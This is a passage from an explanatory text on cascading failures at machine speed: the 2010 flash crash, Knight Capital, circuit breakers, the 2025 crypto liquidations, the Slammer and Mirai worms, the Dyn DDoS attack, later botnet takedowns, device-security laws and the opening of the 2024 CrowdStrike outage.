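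Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms had set their programs to stop after large price moves, and staff now had to decide whether to restart them. With so few buyers left, some sell orders met stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that professional dealers posted because the rules required them to quote something. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) trace the share price of the consulting company Accenture from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50. Someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these came from ordinary savers whose stop orders had been triggered. The exchanges cancelled such trades afterwards, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

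### How a volume target can feed on itself

According to the official account, the program was dangerous because its selling rate was tied to trading volume. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a large seller can safely sell faster. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The program then sells more, which gives the fast traders more contracts to pass around.

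An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that normal volume is V0 = 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells causes m trades in all, counting the sale itself and every later trade as buyers pass the contract on. If volume in one minute is V, the program sells 0.09V in the next, and volume in that minute is V0 + 0.09mV. It stops changing when

V = V0 / (1 − 0.09m)

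| Minutes after the start | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 19,000 | 20,800 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 46,900 | 73,400 |
| 10 | 18,200 | 68,600 | 166,500 |
| 20 | 18,200 | 89,100 | 504,200 |

With m = 5, volume settles at 1.8 times normal. With m = 10 it climbs towards ten times normal, and with m above about 11 it never settles. The loop's branching ratio, the number of trades that each trade causes in the next minute through the program, is 0.09m, which reaches 1 when m is about 11.

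The same instruction can therefore make the program sell slowly or quickly, depending on what other traders do. If each sale caused no other trades (m = 1), the program would need about 76 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. With m = 10, it would need 16 minutes. The example leaves out prices, which fall only if buyers are scarce, and it keeps m constant, although traders change their behaviour in a crisis.

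The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes. If it kept to its target of 9 percent of total volume, that volume averaged nearly 30,000 contracts a minute, about five times the average over the previous three days. This increase isn't enough to calculate m, because trading was already heavy that afternoon.

The CME rejected the emphasis on the program. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a finance blog, quoted its reply that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's 5.7 million, and less than 9 percent of volume while the program was running. The second figure is a poor defence, since a program that follows volume will stay near 9 percent however hard it pushes the market. The CME had a stronger argument when it said that the market's mood was evident well before the sale. The sale was dangerous only because the market was thin. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash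 Really Matters*, which likens modern markets to a nuclear power plant in the manner of Perrow, notes that companies like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

### Whether fast traders made it worse

*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May 2010, using codes that identified the buying and selling accounts. The study isn't fully independent of the official one, because some of the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

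They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading on the three days before the crash. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day but never built up large holdings as intermediaries, and called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. On an average day before the crash, about 15 High Frequency Traders accounted for 34 percent of all volume.

The study found that these traders were far too small to absorb the sale. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500, while the program was to sell 75,000. As prices fell, long-term investors together sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Traders who could hold larger positions bought most of the difference, probably because they were selling shares in the stock market at the same time.

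Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether intermediaries behaved differently during the crash. For each second, they related the change in a group's holdings to price changes in that second and the previous 20. While prices fell, the High Frequency Traders' pattern was statistically almost the same as on the three earlier days, but the Market Makers' pattern changed.

This does not show that the fast traders were harmless, because their ordinary habits may do harm in a thin market. On normal days they were good at trading just before a price moved. They accounted for 55 percent of the aggressive selling (sales that execute immediately against waiting buy orders) in the last 100 contracts before a price drop, compared with 34 percent at other times. Just after the drop their share was only 15 percent. They sold to the last buyers at the old price, which left slower sellers with the new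 one. In an earlier version of their paper, revised in 2014, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the summary of the published version, they report only that the traders' pattern did not change.

The data also cover only completed trades, so nobody can tell from them which firms cancelled their buy orders or stopped placing new ones. The disappearance of buy orders left the E-mini with almost no support by 2:45:28.

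### Markets that lost contact

Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen offer a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, a paper in *Management Science*. They argue that the crash followed a breakdown in arbitrage between the many venues where Americans trade the same thing. By the late 2010s these included a dozen stock exchanges, as well as private trading venues.

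Menkveld (2017) explained the mechanism on his website. In normal times, arbitrageurs buy in the market where a large seller is selling and quickly resell elsewhere, so the seller in effect reaches buyers in every market. When the arbitrageurs stop, only the local buyers are left, and they may be few. The price can then move sharply even though the amount for sale has not changed.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen wrote that prices for the same shares drifted apart across venues shortly before the crash, and that the shares that showed this first were the first to crash. When the gap between the E-mini and SPY was widest, traders could buy the E-mini for over 1 percent less than they could sell SPY, which arbitrageurs would normally never allow. The large seller made most of its trades in the minutes after the breakdown and lost an estimated $98.6 million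 to $229.8 million by selling at poor prices. Yueshen suggested that a measure of such price gaps might warn investors three to ten minutes ahead.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Fear could have made arbitrageurs withdraw and also made prices fall, without the withdrawal causing the fall, and a warning sign drawn from one crash may give many false alarms. Their account is still compatible with the official one if arbitrageurs first spread the selling to the stock market and then withdrew, leaving the E-mini to absorb the rest alone. The links between the markets helped the seller but harmed shareholders, much as connections between power grids can absorb a load or spread a failure.

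Menkveld and Yueshen had the seller's own trading records, which also bear on a dispute about the program. Nanex, a market-data company, claimed that the program never placed orders that would execute at once, which would mean it waited for buyers. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which execute at once at whatever price is available.

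Some traders may also have been looking at old prices. Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book to the millisecond and found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late just as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the trades to be labeled as late, and the recovery began immediately. This casts doubt on the usual view that the five-second pause, which came just before the labels, caused the recovery. The researchers could not tell whether the delays drove traders away or only resulted from the rush, and they call this part of their work preliminary.

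### The case against Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, that is, placing orders he planned to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. Sarao had placed large sell orders in the E-mini a little above the current price and moved them as the price moved, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to execute. If other traders took them as a sign of heavy selling and lowered their prices, he could buy cheaply. The CFTC alleged that this conduct had "directly contributed" to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

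He was guilty, but Aldrich and colleagues considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had piled up in the hour before it, which fits the charge. But when they measured how such imbalances relate to later price changes on a range of days, they found little or no effect. They also argued that he could not have foreseen the crash in any case. They supported the official explanation, a big sale in an already unsettled market, and built a simulation in which this combination produces a crash. In the simulation, the risk of another crash depends on how many fast traders there are for each slower investor.

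They also admitted that nobody outside the firms knows which signals the trading programs used on 6 May. If some of them withdrew in response to order imbalances far from the current price, Sarao's orders might have mattered. One man's modest trading operation could then upset the whole market, and the market's fragility would be more alarming than his conduct.

### Crashes shorter than a second

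The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to watch it, but the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for crashes and spikes too short for that in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2013. They counted a crash whenever a share's price fell at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, and a spike whenever it rose by the same measure. They found 18,520 such events in American shares between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

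Events lasting less than about one second were much more common than longer ones, and their sizes followed a different statistical distribution. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in check. In their model, many programs share only a few strategies, so they crowd into the same trades and move the price together.

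Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had already responded to an earlier version of this work in their 2012 paper *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They examined the events in the four most volatile months of the period and traced most of them to intermarket sweep orders. Normally an exchange that receives a sell order must check whether another exchange offers a better price. A sweep order skips this check because the trader is supposed to be sending orders to the other exchanges at the same time. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can use up the buyers at that price and keep selling at lower prices on the same exchange. If few buyers are waiting, one order can make the price tick down ten times in a fraction of a second.

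If Golub and colleagues are right, most of these events involved no feedback between programs, because a single trader used up the available buyers. The short duration that impressed Johnson and colleagues fits this explanation just as well, since an exchange's computer can fill one order far faster than a person can blink. Golub and colleagues studied only four months, and programs may still have reacted to one another in the events that do not fit their explanation. But the count of 18,520 shows how often prices jump at machine speed, and is a poor measure of how often programs set each other off.

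### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when a fault in its software nearly destroyed it on 1 August 2012. The SEC described the failure in an order of October 2013. Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician installed it on only seven of the system's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

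Power Peg was meant to split a customer's order into many small ones and stop once they added up to the total. In 2005 Knight moved the code that did the counting and did not retest Power Peg. When trading opened, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders for them even after it had bought or sold enough shares. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and funds, covering over 397 million shares. It ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost over $460 million.

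The flash crash involved too much feedback between trading programs, whereas Knight's failure came from the loss of a feedback loop that should have stopped its orders. Knight's orders moved many prices sharply, but the fault stayed inside the firm.

Knight's faulty trading lasted three quarters of an hour, so its staff had far longer to act than anyone had on 6 May, but they still failed to contain it. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began that morning, but Knight hadn't set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked properly, which switched on Power Peg there as well. The trading was too fast for staff to diagnose the fault in time, so Knight needed a limit that would cut it off automatically. A rule that the SEC adopted after the flash crash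 already required brokers to have such controls, and Knight became the first firm that the SEC punished under it.

### Price limits and what they have done

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but they were not triggered on 6 May. The lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the index lost about 9 percent at its worst. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because the rules did not require a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

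Within weeks of the crash, regulators introduced pauses for single shares, and exchanges later banned stub quotes. From 2013 a system called "limit up-limit down" replaced the pauses. It bars trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is typically 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A one-cent Accenture trade would now be impossible, because the price would have to fall through many bands, with a pause each time.

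The system met its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day, most of them exchange-traded funds like SPY. To price such a fund, an arbitrageur must know what the shares inside it are worth. Many of those shares had opened late or were halted, so arbitrageurs held back and some funds fell far below the value of what they owned. When a fund reopened at a very low price, the new price band was low too, so the rebound hit its upper limit and caused another halt. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* (2019), a working paper from the US government's Office of Financial Research, cites both this day and 6 May 2010 as cases in which trouble in one market spread to others.

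A pause can weaken the coupling between a falling price and the programs that react to it. But halting one security removes a price that others depend on, so hundreds of separate pauses can cause the kind of broken link that Menkveld and Yueshen described. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen funds after a halt.

Traders can also react to the circuit breaker itself. China introduced one on 4 January 2016 that stopped the market for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after 7 percent. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the limit, and their selling brought the limit closer. In the United States, wider limits stopped the whole market four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread,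 and each time it reopened after 15 minutes. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, but none of them led to a closure for the rest of the day, as happened in China.

Trading limits in one market do not protect others. Kirilenko and colleagues point to sudden swings in US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014 and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". On 7 October 2016, the pound fell sharply in a few minutes of electronic trading in the currency market, which has no common circuit breaker.

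### Forced selling in crypto markets, October 2025

The clearest recent example of a price loop comes from cryptocurrencies. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 that day, fell to around $105,000, and many smaller coins lost a far larger share of their value. CoinGlass, which tracks these markets, counted over $19 billion of forced liquidations within 24 hours, the largest total on record, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It said the true figure was probably higher, because the largest exchange, Binance, reported only some of its liquidations.

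A liquidation is an automatic sale. Suppose a trader puts up $10 and borrows the rest to bet $100 on bitcoin. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the trader's money, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger liquidations for other traders, without any action by the traders themselves.

The branching ratio of this loop is the percentage fall in price caused by each dollar of forced selling, multiplied by the value of the positions that each further 1 percent fall pushes to their limit. In a hypothetical case, selling $100 million lowers the price by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent fall forces the sale of another $150 million. The first $100 million then causes $75 million more, so the ratio is 0.75 and total sales come to $400 million. If half of the waiting buyers withdraw, the same sales move the price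 twice as far. The ratio becomes 1.5, and the selling continues until new buyers arrive or the borrowed positions run out.

Auto-deleveraging, a feature of crypto exchanges, made the day worse. When a liquidated trader's money does not cover the loss and the exchange's reserve runs short, the exchange closes winning positions on the other side of the bet. Some of those winners were using their bets to offset losses on coins they owned, so closing the bets left them exposed to the fall.

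The other problem was that Binance valued USDe at the price on its own exchange. Many traders had pledged USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, as security for their loans. Its price dropped to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, so Binance's program treated these traders as short of money and sold their positions. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it set the price.

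The announcement was real news, so some of the fall would have happened without any loop, and bitcoin recovered only part of its loss in the following days. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, prices returned within the hour because nothing had changed outside the market. Crypto trading also runs day and night on exchanges with no shared circuit breaker, and most traders whose positions the programs closed never got them back.

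## Self-spreading code and hijacked devices: worms and botnets

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It takes over each machine it reaches and uses it to reach more, so it spreads like an epidemic. The trading programs in the market crashes, by contrast, reacted to one another but stayed on the machines where their owners had installed them. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices controlled by one remote operator, and worms are a common way to build one.

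### How a worm grows and why it stops

The simplest model describes a worm whose copies try internet addresses at random. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that are already infected, and K the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per second at the start. Then

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The left side is the speed at which the infected share grows. The factor a is there because every infected machine searches for others to infect. The factor 1 − a is the chance that a vulnerable machine, once found, is still uninfected. At first this chance is almost 1, and infections double every 0.69/K seconds. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected. After that, copies mostly find machines that already have the worm, and growth stops when no vulnerable machines are left uninfected.

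The table starts with one infected machine and assumes that 75,000 are vulnerable. The last two columns use the doubling times of two real cases, Slammer and Mirai.

| Doubling times elapsed | Infected, if doubling never slowed | Infected, out of 75,000 | Time at 8.5 seconds per doubling | Time at 75 minutes per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 1 min 8 s | 10 hours |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,900 | 1 min 42 s | 15 hours |
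| 16 | 65,536 | 35,000 | 2 min 16 s | 20 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 70,000 | 2 min 50 s | 25 hours |
| 24 | about 17 million | 74,700 | 3 min 24 s | 30 hours |

K equals the number of addresses each copy tries per second, multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Halving the number of vulnerable machines halves the worm's speed as well as its final size. So the software variety that Vinge valued also gives defenders more time to respond to a worm.

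The equation assumes that nobody repairs anything. If owners instead clean a fraction r of the infected machines each second but leave them open to reinfection, the branching ratio at the start is K/r, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans it. The worm dies out if this ratio is below 1, but if it is above 1, the infected share of the vulnerable machines settles at 1 − r/K. With a ratio of 2, for example, half of them are infected at any time despite the constant cleaning.

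### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer, the worm Vinge cited as a hint of how fast a takeoff could be, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch the previous July, but many users had not installed it.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak from traffic that reached networks they were monitoring. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and considered this a minimum.

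The worm spread quickly because it fitted into a single 404-byte message, and an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. The average machine sent about 4,000 a second in the early phase. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, that gives a K of 0.07 per second and a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured one. Moore and colleagues also estimated that each infected machine could infect seven others per minute, which in the equation gives a doubling time of about six seconds, but the difference matters little in practice to anyone trying to respond.

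Slammer would have infected 90 percent of its victims in under three minutes if its spread had followed the equation, but its own traffic clogged the networks it needed and slowed it down. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later magazine article, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) identify two errors in the code that generated random addresses. The errors limited each copy to part of the internet, but the worm still reached nearly all its victims because different copies covered different parts.

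Slammer's traffic overloaded local networks and crashed equipment, though the worm didn't delete or steal anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and so did the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. The internet's main long-distance networks mostly remained stable.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's messages. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the infection, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. To keep the branching ratio below 1 by cleaning alone, owners would have had to disconnect infected machines within about 12 seconds on average. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. They added that Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that carried little other important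 traffic. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

Slammer was clearly a machine-speed event, but its speed mattered only because many people had not installed a patch that had been available for six months.

### Mirai and the cameras

Slammer infected computers that ran database software. In 2016, Mirai similarly infected embedded processors in home and office devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it for seven months, partly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for the probes Mirai sent at random to find new devices.

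Mirai spread through security cameras, video recorders and home routers whose owners had never changed the factory password. The original program contained a list of 62 username and password combinations. The researchers, whose data came partly from Google, Akamai and Dyn, found that the market shares and design decisions of a few manufacturers largely determined which devices ended up in the botnet. The shared passwords were a common cause that made hundreds of thousands of devices vulnerable, and the program then spread from device to device.

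Antonakakis and colleagues report that Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes. At that rate, sixteen doublings would take 20 hours, compared with about two minutes for Slammer. The comparison shows the difference in scale but does not describe Mirai's actual growth. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 by 20 hours, an increase of fewer than three doublings. The total is close to the 65,536 that sixteen doublings of a single machine would produce, but this is a coincidence. A computer had searched the internet for about two hours before the outbreak, so the operator may have started with a list of easy targets.

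Cheap devices spread malware slowly. Most devices infected with Mirai scanned for new targets at less than 250 bytes per second, about 6,000 times slower than Slammer. The researchers suggest that guessing passwords, or a bottleneck in the server that installed the program, may also have slowed Mirai's spread.

The slower pace gave defenders little advantage. Mirai appeared on 1 August, but the earliest reports date from 31 August, and the press took notice only in mid-September. By then it was approaching a steady population of 200,000 to 300,000 devices. An infected camera can keep recording, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Restarting a device removed the infection but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could return. By the same calculation as for Slammer, owners would have had to restart infected devices within 1.8 hours on average to stop the early growth.

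The number of infected devices briefly reached about 600,000 at the end of November, when a new version began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. That version caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, which soon repaired its customers' routers through automatic updates. By late February 2017 about 100,000 devices were still infected. The largest fall was at Telefónica Colombia, where the number of infected devices dropped by 98.5 percent. This suggests that the operator had intervened.

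### Why sites went dark on 21 October 2016

Mirai's operators used their devices mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send so much traffic that a service cannot respond to its real users. On 21 September 2016, one attack hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. A month later, another attack hit Dyn, a New Hampshire company that provided part of the internet's address book.

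That address book is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as netflix.com into the numerical address of a computer. A browser's request goes to a server called a resolver, which often belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it uses the stored answer. Otherwise it asks an authoritative server, which holds the official record. Dyn ran authoritative servers for many large companies. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes explained that when those servers became unreachable, so did the customers' records. The customers' own computers could still be working, but browsers had no way to find them. Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter were among the sites affected.

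Dyn (2016) dated the first wave of the attack from about 11:10 to 13:20 UTC and the second from 15:50 to 17:00, with remaining effects until about 20:30. Steinar Haug, a network consultant in Norway, reported that Dyn's servers did not respond to his servers at all for around four hours in the second wave.

Stored DNS answers could have covered much of the gap if they had lasted longer. But many companies use DNS to direct visitors to the most suitable data centre, and they set their records to expire quickly so that they can change them at short notice. *Dyn, DDoS, and DNS* (Sullivan, 2017), a set of slides for a talk to internet engineers, presents this as a choice between being nimble and being durable.

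Ordinary software then added to the flood. A resolver that gets no answer sends the request again. If a share f of requests fail and the software keeps trying until one succeeds, each lookup takes an average of 1/(1 − f) requests. At 90 percent failure that is 10 requests, and at 95 percent it is 20. The extra requests can overload the servers further and raise f, creating a feedback loop. Dyn estimated that legitimate retries produced 10 to 20 times the normal traffic. An operator quoted in *dns retries amplify attack* (Finch, 2016), a message to a mailing list for DNS engineers, saw up to 35 times more requests going to Dyn. The formula only illustrates why the increase is so large, since real software eventually gives up and some of it queries several servers at once.

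The retries also disguised the size of the attack. Traffic reached Dyn from millions of addresses, but the company estimated that no more than 100,000 devices were hostile. Its staff had to separate the attack traffic from legitimate retries that used the same format. As a remedy, Finch pointed to newer versions of BIND, a widely used DNS program, which act like a circuit breaker by limiting the number of requests to servers that do not answer.

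### A cascade or a weapon

Mirai's growth was a cascade in the strict sense, since each infected device helped to infect others. In the attack on Dyn, the devices instead carried out an operator's instruction, and none of them caused another to join in. The overload then spread without anyone directing it, through retries, which are a form of feedback, and through customers' dependence on Dyn.

Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the operator was probably targeting gaming companies and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. They observed 23 attack commands against Dyn that day, and some of the later ones also targeted Sony's PlayStation network. The Dyn addresses under attack were linked to PlayStation's name servers, and the same botnet was attacking other game services. In December 2020 a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty over it in an American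 court, and prosecutors said the target had been PlayStation. Other attackers may have taken part, since only 71 percent of a sample of the attacking addresses matched known Mirai devices, and a different kind of traffic appeared about 12 minutes after the attack began.

Much of Mirai's use was similarly petty. Its source code became public at the end of September 2016, and the researchers soon found 33 separate groups of control servers. Different versions of the program removed one another from devices, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control addresses.

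Vinge expected people to game a world of networked devices, and the operators of Mirai did. *Dyn issues analysis of ‘complex and sophisticated’ cyberattacks*, a report in the New Hampshire business paper NHBR, quotes Dyn's vice president Scott Hilton saying the attack had opened a conversation about "internet security and volatility". The attack kept websites from loading, but service returned within hours. Slammer is closer to Vinge's fear for the physical world, because it disrupted flights, cash machines and an emergency service, though nobody had aimed it at any of them.

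### A critical density of lamps

Slammer and Mirai spread regardless of where their victims were. Ronen, O’Flynn and colleagues (2016), in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, studied a worm that would spread by radio between nearby devices. They built one for Philips Hue, a popular brand of smart lamp, and showed that it could pass from lamp to lamp. Philips fixed the flaw after they reported it.

Such a worm could cover a city only if the lamps were close enough together. *IoT Goes Nuclear* uses percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points join into one connected whole, to estimate that a city the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometres, would need around 15,000 randomly placed lamps. Below that number the infection dies out locally, but above it the worm can spread everywhere within minutes. An attacker could then switch the city's lights on and off or disable them permanently. The researchers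 thought that Paris had almost certainly passed this number already.

The figure can be checked with a known result. Points scattered at random on a plane form a single large cluster once each has about 4.5 others within range on average. If lamps reach 100 metres, each covers about 0.031 square kilometres, so 105 square kilometres needs about 15,000 lamps. In the random networks that Buldyrev and colleagues studied, an average of one link per node is enough. The threshold is higher for lamps because a lamp's neighbours are mostly also neighbours of one another, so many of the lamps it can reach already have the worm.

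The estimate depends heavily on range. If walls cut the range to 50 metres, the threshold rises to about 60,000 lamps. People also buy lamps in sets, and five in one living room extend the network hardly further than one, so with five per home the threshold would be roughly five times higher. The existence of a threshold is therefore much better established than its value for any particular city.

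In Vinge's design, devices pass messages to neighbours a few metres away. With a range of five metres, covering Paris would take about six million devices. By the same calculation, any network dense enough to carry messages across the city would also be dense enough to carry a worm if the devices shared a flaw. Using a variety of devices would help, because if a worm could infect only one of ten equally common brands, the vulnerable devices would be only a tenth as dense.

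### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the takedowns

Botnets of household devices have grown much larger since 2016. The Aisuru botnet has been active since at least August 2024, and the security company XLab first described Kimwolf, its Android counterpart, in December 2025. According to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026), Kimwolf took over more than 2 million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions and set-top boxes. It reached many of them through other compromised devices inside home networks, which routers normally shield from outside access. American court documents describe both botnets as variants of Mirai. The operators sold access to the botnets to other criminals.

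The largest attack publicly reported by early 2026 lasted 35 seconds and reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's site. Most reports date it to November 2025, while Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* gives 19 December. The two botnets had an estimated one to four million devices. If all of them took part, each had to send only 8 to 31 megabits per second, which many home connections can handle.

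Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, attributed this one to Aisuru and Kimwolf. Its systems detected and blocked attacks of this kind without alerting any staff. Moore and colleagues had called for this sort of automatic defence, and it may explain why an attack 50 times larger caused no outage as famous as Dyn's. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports 47.1 million DDoS attacks in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total, most of them shorter than ten minutes. The count comes from Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks and mainly sees those aimed at its own customers.

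On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department, with authorities in Canada and Germany, announced that it had disrupted the control servers of four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets had infected at least 3 million devices and issued hundreds of thousands of attack commands. The authorities had announced no arrests when The Hacker News reported the operation. Seizing control servers leaves the devices as vulnerable as before, so another operator can try to capture them, as Mirai's rivals did.

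Evidence on the operation's result is mixed. In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026), an item on a Russian technology site, claimed that the operation had brought no improvement in Russia. The item is linked to StormWall, which sells protection against these attacks and has an interest in saying so. In August, Antipov's *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* ("A terabit per second is now the norm", 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted more than 930 extremely powerful attacks in half a year. In September, Woollacott's *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (2026) reported that attacks had become fewer, partly because of law enforcement, but more intense. It linked the greater intensity to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. Rules about cameras or televisions would not affect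 those servers.

Takedowns work best against botnets with a central server. Sality, a Russia-based botnet, passed commands between infected machines and had no central server to seize. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, credits this structure for the botnet's long survival. Authorities and security specialists dismantled it in 2026.

### Laws on device security

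Lawmakers have tried to reduce the number of vulnerable devices. Since 29 April 2024, British rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have banned universal default passwords on most consumer devices that can connect to a network. A password must be unique to the device or chosen by the user. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, though the rules set no minimum period. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

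The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, goes further. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and receive security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Most products sold before that date are exempt from these design rules unless the manufacturer substantially changes them.

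There is still no good measurement of either law's effect on infection rates. The British rules cover only products sold in Britain and leave older devices in use, so the growth of Aisuru and Kimwolf after April 2024 doesn't show that the rules failed. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 percent of the devices Mirai used to attack Krebs's site. The British ban addresses the weakness that the original Mirai exploited, and would presumably have slowed it if manufacturers everywhere had complied. The ban would have done less against the version that used a flaw in routers, or against Kimwolf, which reached devices through home networks.

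Sullivan doubted that insecure devices were the main problem. He argued that the internet lets any machine send traffic to any other, so an attack becomes possible whenever attackers control too many machines of any kind. He was also wary of remedies such as a licence to connect, which would limit the network's openness. This is a fair objection to relying on device rules alone, but Mirai shows that cheap devices with shared passwords made it unusually easy for attackers to take over large numbers of machines.

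The evidence so far is stronger for updates. Deutsche Telekom could repair its routers quickly in 2016 because it already had an automatic way to reach them, and the Cyber Resilience Act makes automatic security updates the default where suitable. Automatic updates also let a manufacturer change all its devices at once, so a faulty update can reach them as quickly as a repair.

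## One faulty file, many machines: CrowdStrike and the cloud outages of 2025

On Friday 19 July 2024 a routine update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches its customers' computers for signs of an attack, but no attacker was involved in this failure. The update was a file of search patterns, not program code, and one pattern made Falcon look for a piece of data that did not exist.

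### The missing twenty-first value

Falcon runs a program called the sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. The first is a new version of the sensor, which contains code. CrowdStrike tests each new version, runs it on its own computers and passes it to a few early customers before releasing it to everyone. Cautious customers can stay one or two versions behind. The second is "Rapid Response Content", which consists of patterns that tell the existing sensor what to look for. CrowdStrike treated these files as data and sent them out without such stages, because attackers change their methods quickly. Customers could not hold them back.

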